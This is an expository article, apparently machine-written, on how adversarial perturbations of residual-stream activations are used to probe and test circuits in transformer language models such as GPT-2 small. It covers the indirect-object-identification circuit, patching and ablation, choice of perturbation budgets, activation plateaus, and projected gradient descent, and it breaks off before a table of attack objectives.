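# How adversarial perturbations of activations alter circuits in transformer language models

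## Transformers, circuits and perturbed activations

A transformer language model turns text into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next word. These internal vectors are called activations. A circuit is a small set of the model's parts that together perform one task, such as working out which of two people received a gift. To learn what a circuit depends on, researchers change the activations and observe which changes impair the task. An adversarial perturbation is the worst-case version of such a change. An optimisation procedure searches for a small vector that makes the model fail the task when added to the activations at one layer, even though the prompt stays the same.

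### The parts of a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still commonly study, this vector has 768 entries. Each token position then carries a running total called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this total and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds from outside becomes part of the sum in the same way.

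Each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads, followed by a block called an MLP. Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up. Writing x_j for the residual stream at position j, a head's output at position i is

head(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The formula has two separable parts. The attention weight A_ij is the weight that the head, at position i, gives to position j. To compute it, the head multiplies x_i by one matrix to form a query and x_j by another to form a key, takes their dot product, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. This is the QK (query-key) part, which determines where the head reads. The product W_O W_V is the OV (output-value) part, which determines what the head copies from there. The QK part is much easier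 to inspect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, whereas the value vector is a dense list of numbers that need not correspond to anything a human can name.

An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to, and V-composition changes what information it moves from them. A perturbation to an activation can spread through any of these routes.

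The MLP is a block of artificial neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model applies a layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their overall size. It then applies a matrix called the unembedding, which produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit is 3.5 higher than another's, the first token is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as the second. The model also applies a normalisation of the same kind to the input of every attention and MLP block, so the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the vector already in the stream.

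### One circuit in full

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Predicting it is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated similar prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

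A model can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that implement roughly this procedure and sorted them into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | at "went", reading the first "John" | records which token came just before |
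| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, and more weakly 0.10 | at the second "John", reading the first | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and more weakly 5.8, 5.9 | at the second "John", reading "went" | the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the final "to", reading the second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
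| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at "to", reading "Mary" | copies the name into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | at "to", mostly reading "Mary" | lowers the score of the name it reads |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | at "to" | mostly minor, until the name movers fail |

The chain uses all three kinds of composition. At the word "went", the previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads match that record through their keys and so attend to "went", while the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both groups write a signal at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads read this signal as a value, move it to the final "to" and write it into the queries of the name movers. This suppresses attention to "John", so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and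 copy her name.

One component of the signal identifies the repeated name and the other identifies the position where it first appeared. The position has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from specially built sentences, reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both components took it to −3.16, and the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The answer depends on a fairly small amount of information carried by four heads, which is a reason to expect that a small, well-aimed perturbation could do a lot of harm.

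The negative name movers push the model's output away from the correct answer. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would prevent large losses when it is wrong.

Formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Wang and colleagues disabled every attention head outside their circuit and recovered a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of its performance. How closely a circuit matches the full model in this way is called its faithfulness. They left the MLPs running throughout, and the model needs them for this task, since disabling every MLP after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how information about names moves between positions in a model whose MLPs are intact.

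Indirect object identification has remained a common test case. For instance, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies it in models without MLPs, where the residual stream contains only embeddings and head outputs.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. TransformerLens is a software library that gives access to a model's internals, and its tutorial notebook *Exploratory Analysis Demo* applies the technique to a task in which the model must predict a name. One clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The corrupted version replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Over eight such prompts, the logit difference (the clean prompt's right answer minus the other name) averages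 3.55 on clean runs and −3.55 on corrupted ones.

The experimenter saves every activation from the clean run, starts the corrupted run, overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one token position with the saved vector, and lets the run continue. If the logit difference rises back towards 3.55, that vector contained the information that separates the two prompts. Repeating this for each layer and position gives a map of where that information is. On this task it is highly localised. In the early layers only the second name matters, and in layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, the information moves to the final "to". The other positions hardly matter.

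The notebook also patches each head's values and attention pattern separately. Restoring the values accounts for most of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, while the attention pattern matters most for the duplicate-token, induction and name-mover heads.

As Nanda (2023) stresses in *Attribution Patching*, such a map follows the information about which name came second. It does not show what the model computes from that information, and anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, cancels out.

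The direction of patching also affects what an experiment can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish denoising from noising. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find what is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find what is necessary to maintain it. If the answer needs two heads at once, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising one alone restores nothing. If either head is enough on its own, denoising one restores the behaviour, and noising one leaves it intact. An adversarial perturbation belongs with noising because it is applied to a working run to find what breaks it.

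Ablation removes a component's contribution rather than replacing it with a specific alternative. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the output's average value. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over other prompts. These prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average still indicated that a name was present but not which name was repeated.

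Ablation can give a misleading measure of how much a head contributes. In the TransformerLens notebook, name mover head 9.9 directly contributes 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference, so zeroing it should leave 0.57. The measured difference is 2.92 because other heads, including backup name movers, change their output and compensate for much of the loss.

### What makes a perturbation adversarial

Let h be the residual stream at layer ℓ. The experimenter replaces it with

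h′ = h + δ, where the length of δ is at most ε

and lets the remaining layers run on h′. The bound ε is the budget, and length usually means ordinary Euclidean length. What makes δ adversarial is how it comes about: among all vectors within the budget, an optimiser looks for the one that does most damage. In the notation of Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, f is the part of the model before the chosen layer, g the part after it, and the attacker maximises the loss L(g(f(x) + δ), y) for prompt x and correct answer y. The vector may be specific to each prompt, as in *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), or a single shared δ may have to work on every prompt of a task.

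Random noise of the same length is the natural control, and it has a much weaker effect. For small δ, the loss changes by approximately g·δ, where g now stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Pointing δ along the gradient raises the loss most, by about ε times the gradient's length. A random direction in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along the gradient, or about 1/28 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, and half the time it lowers the loss. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) note in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that in high dimensions an average noise vector is nearly orthogonal to the gradient.

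The first experiments on images already showed that small optimised distortions can reduce accuracy more than much larger random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered handwritten digits with optimised distortions that had a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

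Patching and ablation also change h, and the change can always be written as an added vector. For a patch, δ is the donor activation minus the original. But the data determine this vector without any search, and nothing limits its length. Replacing a state outright can also erase what was there and bring in something new at the same time. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) separates these two effects by overwriting the residual stream at a name's second mention, once with a state from a matched prompt and once with a random vector that has the same length as the original but brings in no name.

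A steering vector is closer in form to an adversarial perturbation, since it too is added to the residual stream. But it is meant to produce a chosen behaviour, and it usually comes from averaging activations rather than searching for the worst case. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) takes the mean activation over 20 prompts that show a behaviour, subtracts the mean over 20 that do not, and adds the difference times a multiplier, with no limit on the size of the result. The length of the difference grew from 0.33 at the first layer to 221 at layer 35, so the same multiplier gave perturbations of very different sizes. When an attacker aims for one particular wrong answer, the purposes are similar, and the adversarial perturbation differs only in that it is found by search and kept within a size budget.

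A model can also be misled by changing its prompt instead of its activations. Wang and colleagues did this to GPT-2 small by adding a sentence that repeats the indirect object's name. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, however, and its effects begin at the embedding and run through every layer. Casper and colleagues note that real inputs cannot reach every possible hidden state, so perturbing activations directly can produce states that no prompt can. This makes failures easier to find, but a failure found this way may not occur with any real text.

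### Where the idea came from, and its uses

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for distorted images in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described the distortions as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings instead, because words are discrete and cannot be changed by a small amount. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), Fort attacked the activations of language models directly. Casper and colleagues trained models to withstand perturbations of the residual stream, aiming to protect them from unforeseen failures.

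Adversarial perturbations are useful for studying circuits because the experimenter does not have to guess in advance which differences matter. Patching reveals only the differences built into the prompts, whereas an optimiser searches every direction at the chosen layer. Tracing the direction it finds forward through the attention heads indicates what the circuit is sensitive to.

The other use is to test a proposed circuit. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, then disabling some of its heads should hurt the circuit and the full model equally. When Wang and colleagues disabled randomly chosen sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the full model stayed close. But when they used a greedy search to look for sets that would widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the 26-head circuit was missing something the model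 uses.

An adversary with no restrictions can make a correct explanation of a model appear wrong. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which tests a proposed breakdown of a model into parts by ablating adversarially chosen ones, explains why. Parts that are inactive on a given input still contribute a little noise, some positive and some negative. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions can make the rest add up to a large error, even if the breakdown is correct. The paper's remedy is to look for ablations that change the output on many inputs at once. Much the same reasoning favours a shared perturbation over one tuned to a single prompt.

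## Choosing the layer, the positions and the size of the perturbation

Before an optimiser can search for a perturbation, the experimenter has to choose the layer, component and one or more token positions to perturb, the norm that measures the perturbation's size, and the budget that limits it. A poor choice can make a robust circuit look fragile or a fragile one look robust. Most of the evidence on how to choose comes from experiments with random directions, or with paths from one real activation to another.

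### Component and positions

Experimenters usually perturb the whole residual stream. Every later head and MLP reads from it, so the optimiser can affect any downstream part of the circuit without the experimenter choosing that part in advance. The alternative is to perturb the output of a single attention head before it is added to the stream. The experimenter then knows that any damage starts at that head, and the search is smaller, since a head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions and the stream has 768. This suits a narrow question, such as how much the name mover heads depend on the output of S-inhibition head 8.6.

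Results for the residual stream may also carry over better to other copies of a model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares the activations of models retrained from different random seeds. Attention heads varied notably between the copies, especially in the middle layers, while the residual stream was consistently more stable. The study did not perturb the activations, so it only suggests that a weakness in the stream is more likely to recur in other copies than one tied to a particular head.

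Because attention in these models runs from earlier tokens to later ones, a vector added at one position can affect only that position and the ones after it. Many experiments perturb only the final position, which is simple but misses part of the circuit. On the indirect-object task, a vector added at the final "to" cannot affect the duplicate-token heads, which act at the second "John". Perturbing every position can affect the whole circuit, but it also allows a larger total perturbation. If the vector at each of n positions can have length up to ε, their combined length can reach ε√n, which is 4ε for a 16-token prompt.

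The first token needs separate treatment because transformers often have "massive activations" there, meaning a few entries far larger than the rest. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them as early as the first layer, and the residual stream then carries them through the network. A budget set as a fraction of each activation's norm would allow a much larger perturbation at this token than at any other. The experimenter can leave the first token unperturbed or cap its budget at the level used for the other tokens.

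### Adding a vector or rotating the activation

Limiting the size of a perturbation requires choosing a norm. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked image classifiers, they limited the change to any single pixel. The same rule in GPT-2 small would let each of the 768 entries of the residual stream change by at most ε, so the perturbation could have a Euclidean length of up to about 28ε. The limit would also depend on the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues argue that the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would give the same model. Euclidean length is the more natural measure here because rotation doesn't change it.

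Adding δ to h usually changes the length of the activation as well as its direction. To isolate the direction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the activation by an angle α instead:

h(α) = cos(α) · h + sin(α) · ‖h‖ · u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to h. The rotation keeps the length fixed and moves the activation a straight-line distance of 2‖h‖ sin(α/2). *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that typos in real text have a similar effect, turning the activation at the typo's position by a large angle while leaving its length about the same. Addition is still more convenient for a shared perturbation, because rotating different activations towards one direction displaces each of them differently.

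### What counts as small

The length of a perturbation has to be judged against a reference, such as the length of the activation it is added to. The activation's length is easy to compute, and the comparison suits a model that normalises the input to every block. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream entering layer 1 (counting from zero) typically has a length of about 56, according to Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. A perturbation of length 10 would be about 18% of that.

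The distance between two real activations is a more useful reference for choosing ε. A perturbation of that length could turn one prompt's activation into another's, so it would not be surprising if it broke the task. Giglemiani and colleagues report a mean distance of about 40 at layer 1. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports a mean of 81.59 at the entrance to layer 6. A perturbation of length 40 is therefore about as long as the mean distance at layer 1 but only about half as long as the mean distance at layer 6. An experimenter who keeps ε fixed while moving deeper into the model is in effect weakening the attack.

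*Latent Undertow* applies the same idea to angles. It measures perturbations against the average angle between activations from different prompts, 34.6°, which corresponds to a displacement of about 0.59 times the activation's length.

A third yardstick is the length at which perturbations in random directions begin to change the output. An attack that succeeds well below this length exploits a specific weakness. This yardstick takes more work to establish, because the experimenter has to measure how the output changes over a range of lengths, and the result depends heavily on how the random directions are chosen.

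### Which random directions to compare with

Lee and Heimersheim ran GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens of web text and added a vector αd to the residual stream entering layer 6, where d is a unit vector. They increased α from 0 to 101, a little beyond the mean distance between activations. At each value of α they computed the KL divergence between the original and the perturbed next-token predictions, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They did this for five kinds of direction d. A "simulated" activation in the table is a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

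| Direction, before scaling to length one | Subtracts h? | Average effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Noise spread equally over all dimensions | no | smallest |
| One simulated activation minus another | no | larger |
| One unrelated real activation minus another | no | nearly the same as for simulated ones |
| A simulated activation minus h | yes | larger again |
| A real activation minus h | yes | largest |

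The directions that subtract h come from *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024). Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a simulated one, and took this as evidence that the model is more sensitive to directions it uses in its computation. But moving from h to any other activation gradually removes h, so part of the effect comes from losing the original content. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference of two unrelated activations, the gap between real and simulated directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 report saying he was less confident in its result.

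The choice of baseline has misled researchers before. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, with some error. Wes Gurnee found that this error changed GPT-2's output far more than random noise of the same length, which looked like a defect in SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this result, but the difference in effect mostly disappeared when they replaced the random noise with the difference between two unrelated activations. At layer 6, the SAE error and this new baseline had nearly the same effect, although the match varied at other layers.

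An optimised perturbation would also look impressive next to equal noise in all dimensions, so a fairer control is the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the same length. It also helps to measure how much of δ points along −h, since optimisation may produce a perturbation that works by erasing the activation. Lee and Heimersheim caution that they compared averages and that the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

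### Activation plateaus and stable regions

The damage from a random perturbation does not grow in proportion to its length. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated the activation at the last position of 10-token texts, at the input to layer 1 of GPT-2 small. When they started from a real activation, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, a flat stretch they called an activation plateau, and then changed quickly. When they started from a simulated activation, the output began to change at once. For an activation of length 56, a 40° rotation is a displacement of about 38, close to the mean distance between two real activations at that layer.

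Giglemiani and colleagues found the sharp change somewhat earlier. They moved 1,000 activations in straight lines and tracked the residual stream after the last layer instead of the predictions. The stream changed fastest at an average length of about 21 when they moved toward another real activation, and about 26 when they moved toward a simulated one. Both directions subtract h, which probably shortens the plateau. The exact edge of the plateau depends on the path and the measurement, but in both experiments it lies at a large fraction of the distance between real activations.

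Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last-position activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with A + α(B − A), and measured how far the model's final activation moved. For one pair of prompts, ending "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output stayed close to that of the first prompt as α rose from 0, then jumped, and stayed close to that of the second until α reached 1. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly with α. They interpret this to mean that the residual stream divides into stable regions, and that similar prompts fall in the same one.

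Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues found similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, but they rotated activations towards chosen directions instead of moving them along paths between prompts.

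The effect of a perturbation also depends on its layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation plateaus* that plateaus in GPT-2 Large become flatter, and the boundaries between them sharper, with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Freezing the attention blocks at their average output along the path made little difference, but freezing the MLPs in the same way removed the plateaus entirely. This complicates the study of circuits of attention heads, such as the one Wang and colleagues found. If GPT-2 small works the same way, much of the tolerance that an attack has to overcome comes from MLPs, which that circuit leaves out.

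### What plateaus imply for optimised directions

An optimiser can do much harm within a small budget only if plateaus are narrower in some directions than in others, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that they are. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap slightly and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A model that corrects for this noise should not respond to small amounts of many features at once, but should respond to a larger amount of one. *Finding features in transformers* infers that a perturbation along a feature direction should take effect at a shorter length than one along a random direction, which should behave like noise. An optimiser that maximises damage would then tend to find feature directions.

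Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested part of this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which a late layer's response crossed a threshold. Some of their directions came from MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that optimises a vector to change later activations as much as possible. Others were contrastive, meaning average differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They modelled the response to a displacement v as an increasing function of

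Σ_i w_i |f_i · v|^p

where the f_i are candidate feature directions and the w_i are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2, a perturbation split evenly between two equally sensitive directions works as well as one concentrated on either. If p is greater than 2, the split perturbation has to be larger. In Gemma-2-9B the fitted p averaged 2.42 for contrastive directions, 2.28 for SAE directions and 2.21 for MELBO directions, but only 2.03 for random ones. The 95% interval for MELBO runs from 2.01 to 2.42, so that result only just excludes 2.

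This preference is modest. The formula implies that a perturbation split evenly between two equally sensitive directions has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as one along either direction alone, which is about 6% further for contrastive directions and 3% for MELBO. Sensitivity differs far more from one direction to another. Measured by KL divergence, it varied by a factor of up to about 70 across the directions tested, so an optimiser has plenty of room to improve on a random choice.

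The same study includes a two-layer toy network whose true features are known. Perturbations along two single features left the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3, those along an even mixture of the two at 4.7, and those in random directions at 5.9. Even a perturbation exactly along a true feature therefore needed about 70% of the length of a random one. Language models may differ a good deal from this toy network. MELBO maximises the change in a later activation, whether or not that change harms a task. None of these experiments optimised a direction against the loss on a task, so they don't show how early such a direction would leave the plateau.

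An attack can succeed without finding a few critical directions. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), small changes spread over thousands of directions can shift the next-token prediction more than completely randomising a few directions closely tied to that prediction. Later layers can partly repair damage to those few directions.

### How perturbations grow and shrink with depth

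Three studies from 2026 used the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input, to follow small perturbations through the layers. Its singular values give the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks a very small perturbation in different directions. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of the whole stack.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. They summarised each product of Jacobians by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a change still has an effect at the end of the network. The effective rank is exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j² and σ_i are the singular values. In Llama, it is about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer alone, but only 6.7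 for the path from the first layer to the end. The full-path figure is 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo, it falls from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so the bottleneck is mostly learned.

A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has about 4% of its length in any given seven-dimensional subspace. If about seven directions matter from the first layer onwards, most of a short random perturbation at that layer has almost no effect on the final state. An optimiser that finds those seven directions can change the final state much more with a perturbation of the same length.

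*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measures how much two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, stretch a perturbation in the most strongly stretched direction at several points in training. The measure is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the logarithm of the largest stretching factor. For single layers, Farid subtracts the growth of the residual stream. In Pythia-160M, the average single-layer exponent rose from 0.59 to 2.17 during training, so the typical stretching factor rose from about 1.8 to 8.8. The exponent for the whole stack, divided by the number of layers, rose only from 0.45 to 0.58. Each layer became much more sensitive, but the direction stretched most mostly differs from one layer to the next. Still, an exponent of 0.58 per layer over 12 layers amounts to roughly a thousandfold growth in the worst direction, before allowing for growth of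 the residual stream.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added small random vectors to a token's embedding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tracked their size through the layers. The perturbations grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. The same happened in Phi-4-mini. The Jacobians of the separate blocks showed that attention and the MLPs can both amplify a perturbation. Normalisation counteracts this by removing the part that points along the activation and dividing the rest by the activation's size. The residual connection carries the original perturbation forward unchanged.

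In the middle layers, the size of the perturbation was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. This is consistent with the plateaus because the perturbations were tiny, typically less than a thousandth of a unit long. Jacobians also describe only very small perturbations, so none of these measurements can show what happens when a larger one crosses the boundary of a stable region.

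In these studies, early layers had the strongest effect on a perturbation. Jaca and colleagues found that perturbations grew fastest there, and Fernando and Guitchounts found the steepest narrowing to a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts also found, as did Farid, that successive layers favour different directions. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, the match between the directions that one layer writes most strongly and those that the next layer reads most strongly was close to chance. An attacker therefore gains little by choosing the direction that the next layer amplifies most, and should optimise through all the remaining layers.

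### Choosing the layer

Perturbing an early layer should give the clearest contrast between optimised and random perturbations. The plateaus that random perturbations encounter are flattest there, and perturbations in the best directions have the most layers in which to grow. The whole circuit is also downstream of the perturbation. But an early perturbation may work by effectively changing the input. Close to the embedding, a vector that turns "John" into "Mary" makes the model give the wrong answer even if the circuit processes the altered name correctly.

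A vector added at a late layer and the final position can raise the score of the wrong answer directly through the unembedding, without involving the circuit. Heads in earlier layers run as usual, so the experimenter learns nothing about them from the attack. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, for example, are in layers 7 and 8, so the experimenter has to add the vector before the layer whose heads they want to study.

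No single layer suits every question, so an experimenter can repeat the attack at each layer and rescale the perturbation budget ε each time. If ε is set to 10% of the mean distance between real activations, it would be about 4 at layer 1 of GPT-2 small and about 8 at layer 6.

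## Computing an adversarial perturbation

After choosing a layer, the positions and a budget ε, the experimenter keeps the prompt and the model's weights fixed and searches within that budget for the perturbation δ that maximises an objective J(δ), which rises as the model does worse. The simplest method computes the gradient of J once, while stronger methods recompute it several times because it changes as the activation moves.

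### A single gradient step

Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the activation, measured at δ = 0. As noted earlier, a short δ changes J by about g·δ. This linear estimate equals ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when δ points along g and uses the whole budget:

δ = ε g/‖g‖, which raises J by about ε‖g‖

Suppose the budget instead limits each entry of δ to between −ε and ε. Entry i then adds g_i δ_i to the objective, which is at most ε|g_i|, so the best choice is

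δ = ε sign(g), which raises J by about ε Σ_i |g_i|

This is the fast gradient sign method that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) applies it to the hidden layers of image classifiers. Park and Lee point out that the hidden-layer gradients require no extra computation, since backpropagation already passes through those layers to reach the input. In a language model, one forward and one backward pass are likewise enough to compute a one-step attack for every layer and position.

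If each position has its own budget, the attack adds ε g_t/‖g_t‖ at every position t. If all positions share one budget, the perturbation at position t is proportional to the gradient g_t, so positions with small gradients are barely perturbed. The sizes of the perturbations under a shared budget therefore show, to a first approximation, which positions matter most to the objective.

Suppose, for illustration, that the logit difference on a prompt is 3.5 and its gradient at some layer of GPT-2 small has length 0.25. Moving directly against the gradient lowers the logit difference by 0.25 per unit of length, so the linear estimate of the perturbation length needed to reach zero is 3.5/0.25 = 14. A random direction in 768 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of √(2/(768π)), or about 0.029, with the gradient. Even with its sign chosen to lower the logit difference, a random direction lowers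 it by only about 0.007 per unit, so the estimated length is about 486, roughly 35 times as long.

Real networks depart from both estimates. The activation entering layer 1 of GPT-2 small has a length of about 56. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 486 would increase the length to about 489, and the normalisation before each block would then shrink the original activation to about 11% of its former strength. The model would probably fail with a much shorter vector, because the noise would obscure the activation. The optimised vector of length 14 would shrink the original activation by only about 3%.

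The gradient also changes as the perturbation grows, because attention scores pass through a softmax, MLP neurons switch on and off, and activation plateaus make the loss nearly flat near the starting point and steep further out. The gradient at the starting point may not point towards the nearest edge of a plateau. Park and Lee show that the leading error in the linear estimate grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so doubling δ doubles the predicted effect but quadruples this error.

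*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much the number of attack steps matters in GPT-2 small. On ordinary web text, a ten-step attack on the token embeddings raised the loss of a normally trained copy by 1.642 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of cross-entropy). The losses under the ten-step and single-step attacks differed by 0.907 nats. If the ten-step attack was the stronger one, the single-step attack raised the loss by 0.735 nats, less than half as much.

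### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a series of short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The name comes from minimisation, but an attacker uses the same procedure to climb. For a Euclidean budget it runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activation h at the chosen layer and positions.
2. Start δ at a random point with length at most ε.
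3. Run the remaining layers on h + δ and compute J.
4. Backpropagate to get the gradient g of J with respect to δ, leaving the weights unchanged.
5. Take a step of fixed length η: δ ← δ + η g/‖g‖.
6. Project back into the budget: if ‖δ‖ is greater than ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until J has stopped improving for several steps, or until a fixed maximum. Keep the best δ found, which may not be the last.
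8. Repeat from several random starts and keep the best result.

The rescaling in step 6 gives the point within the budget closest to δ. If the budget instead limits each entry, step 6 clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε, and step 5 uses the sign of the gradient.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses eight steps of length ε/5 from a random start. If the gradient never changed, an attack starting from zero would reach the best point in five steps. An attack starting at the edge of the budget and at right angles to the gradient, which is typical of a random point in many dimensions, would achieve about 91% of the possible increase in loss after eight steps. With a real loss, the gradient changes as the perturbation moves, so a serious attack needs more than eight steps. Park and Lee test their image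 classifiers with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

How far an attack can move an activation depends on both the number of steps and their size. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and a budget of 2.0. If each step changes each entry by at most the learning rate, eight steps can move a 4,096-dimensional activation at one position by at most about 0.5. An attack that starts from zero would then never reach its budget, so the final length of δ is worth printing.

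Some researchers add a constraint to keep the perturbed activations realistic. Casper and colleagues clip them to the minimum and maximum of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. This constraint is weak if a few entries are far larger than the rest, as they often are in transformers. Casper and colleagues also tried scaling the limit on the perturbation's size so that entries that normally vary more could change more, but found no clear difference in their results.

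Projection works only when the constraint has a simple shape. *Same Question, Different Words* reverses the usual problem by looking for the longest perturbation that leaves the loss almost unchanged, as a stand-in for a paraphrase. No simple formula projects a vector onto the set of such perturbations, so the method adds a penalty, λ times the excess change in loss. It alternates between updating δ and updating λ, which grows while the perturbation violates the constraint. The same technique could search for the shortest perturbation that brings the logit difference to zero, which would avoid choosing ε in advance.

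### Choosing what to maximise

An attack can lower the probability of the correct answer, raise the probability of a chosen wrong answer, or disturb a specific part of the circuit. The table gives possible objectives for the prompt about Mary and John, where the correct answer is "Mary". In the table, p is a probability after the softmax, o is a head's output, and s is a head's attention score before the softmax.

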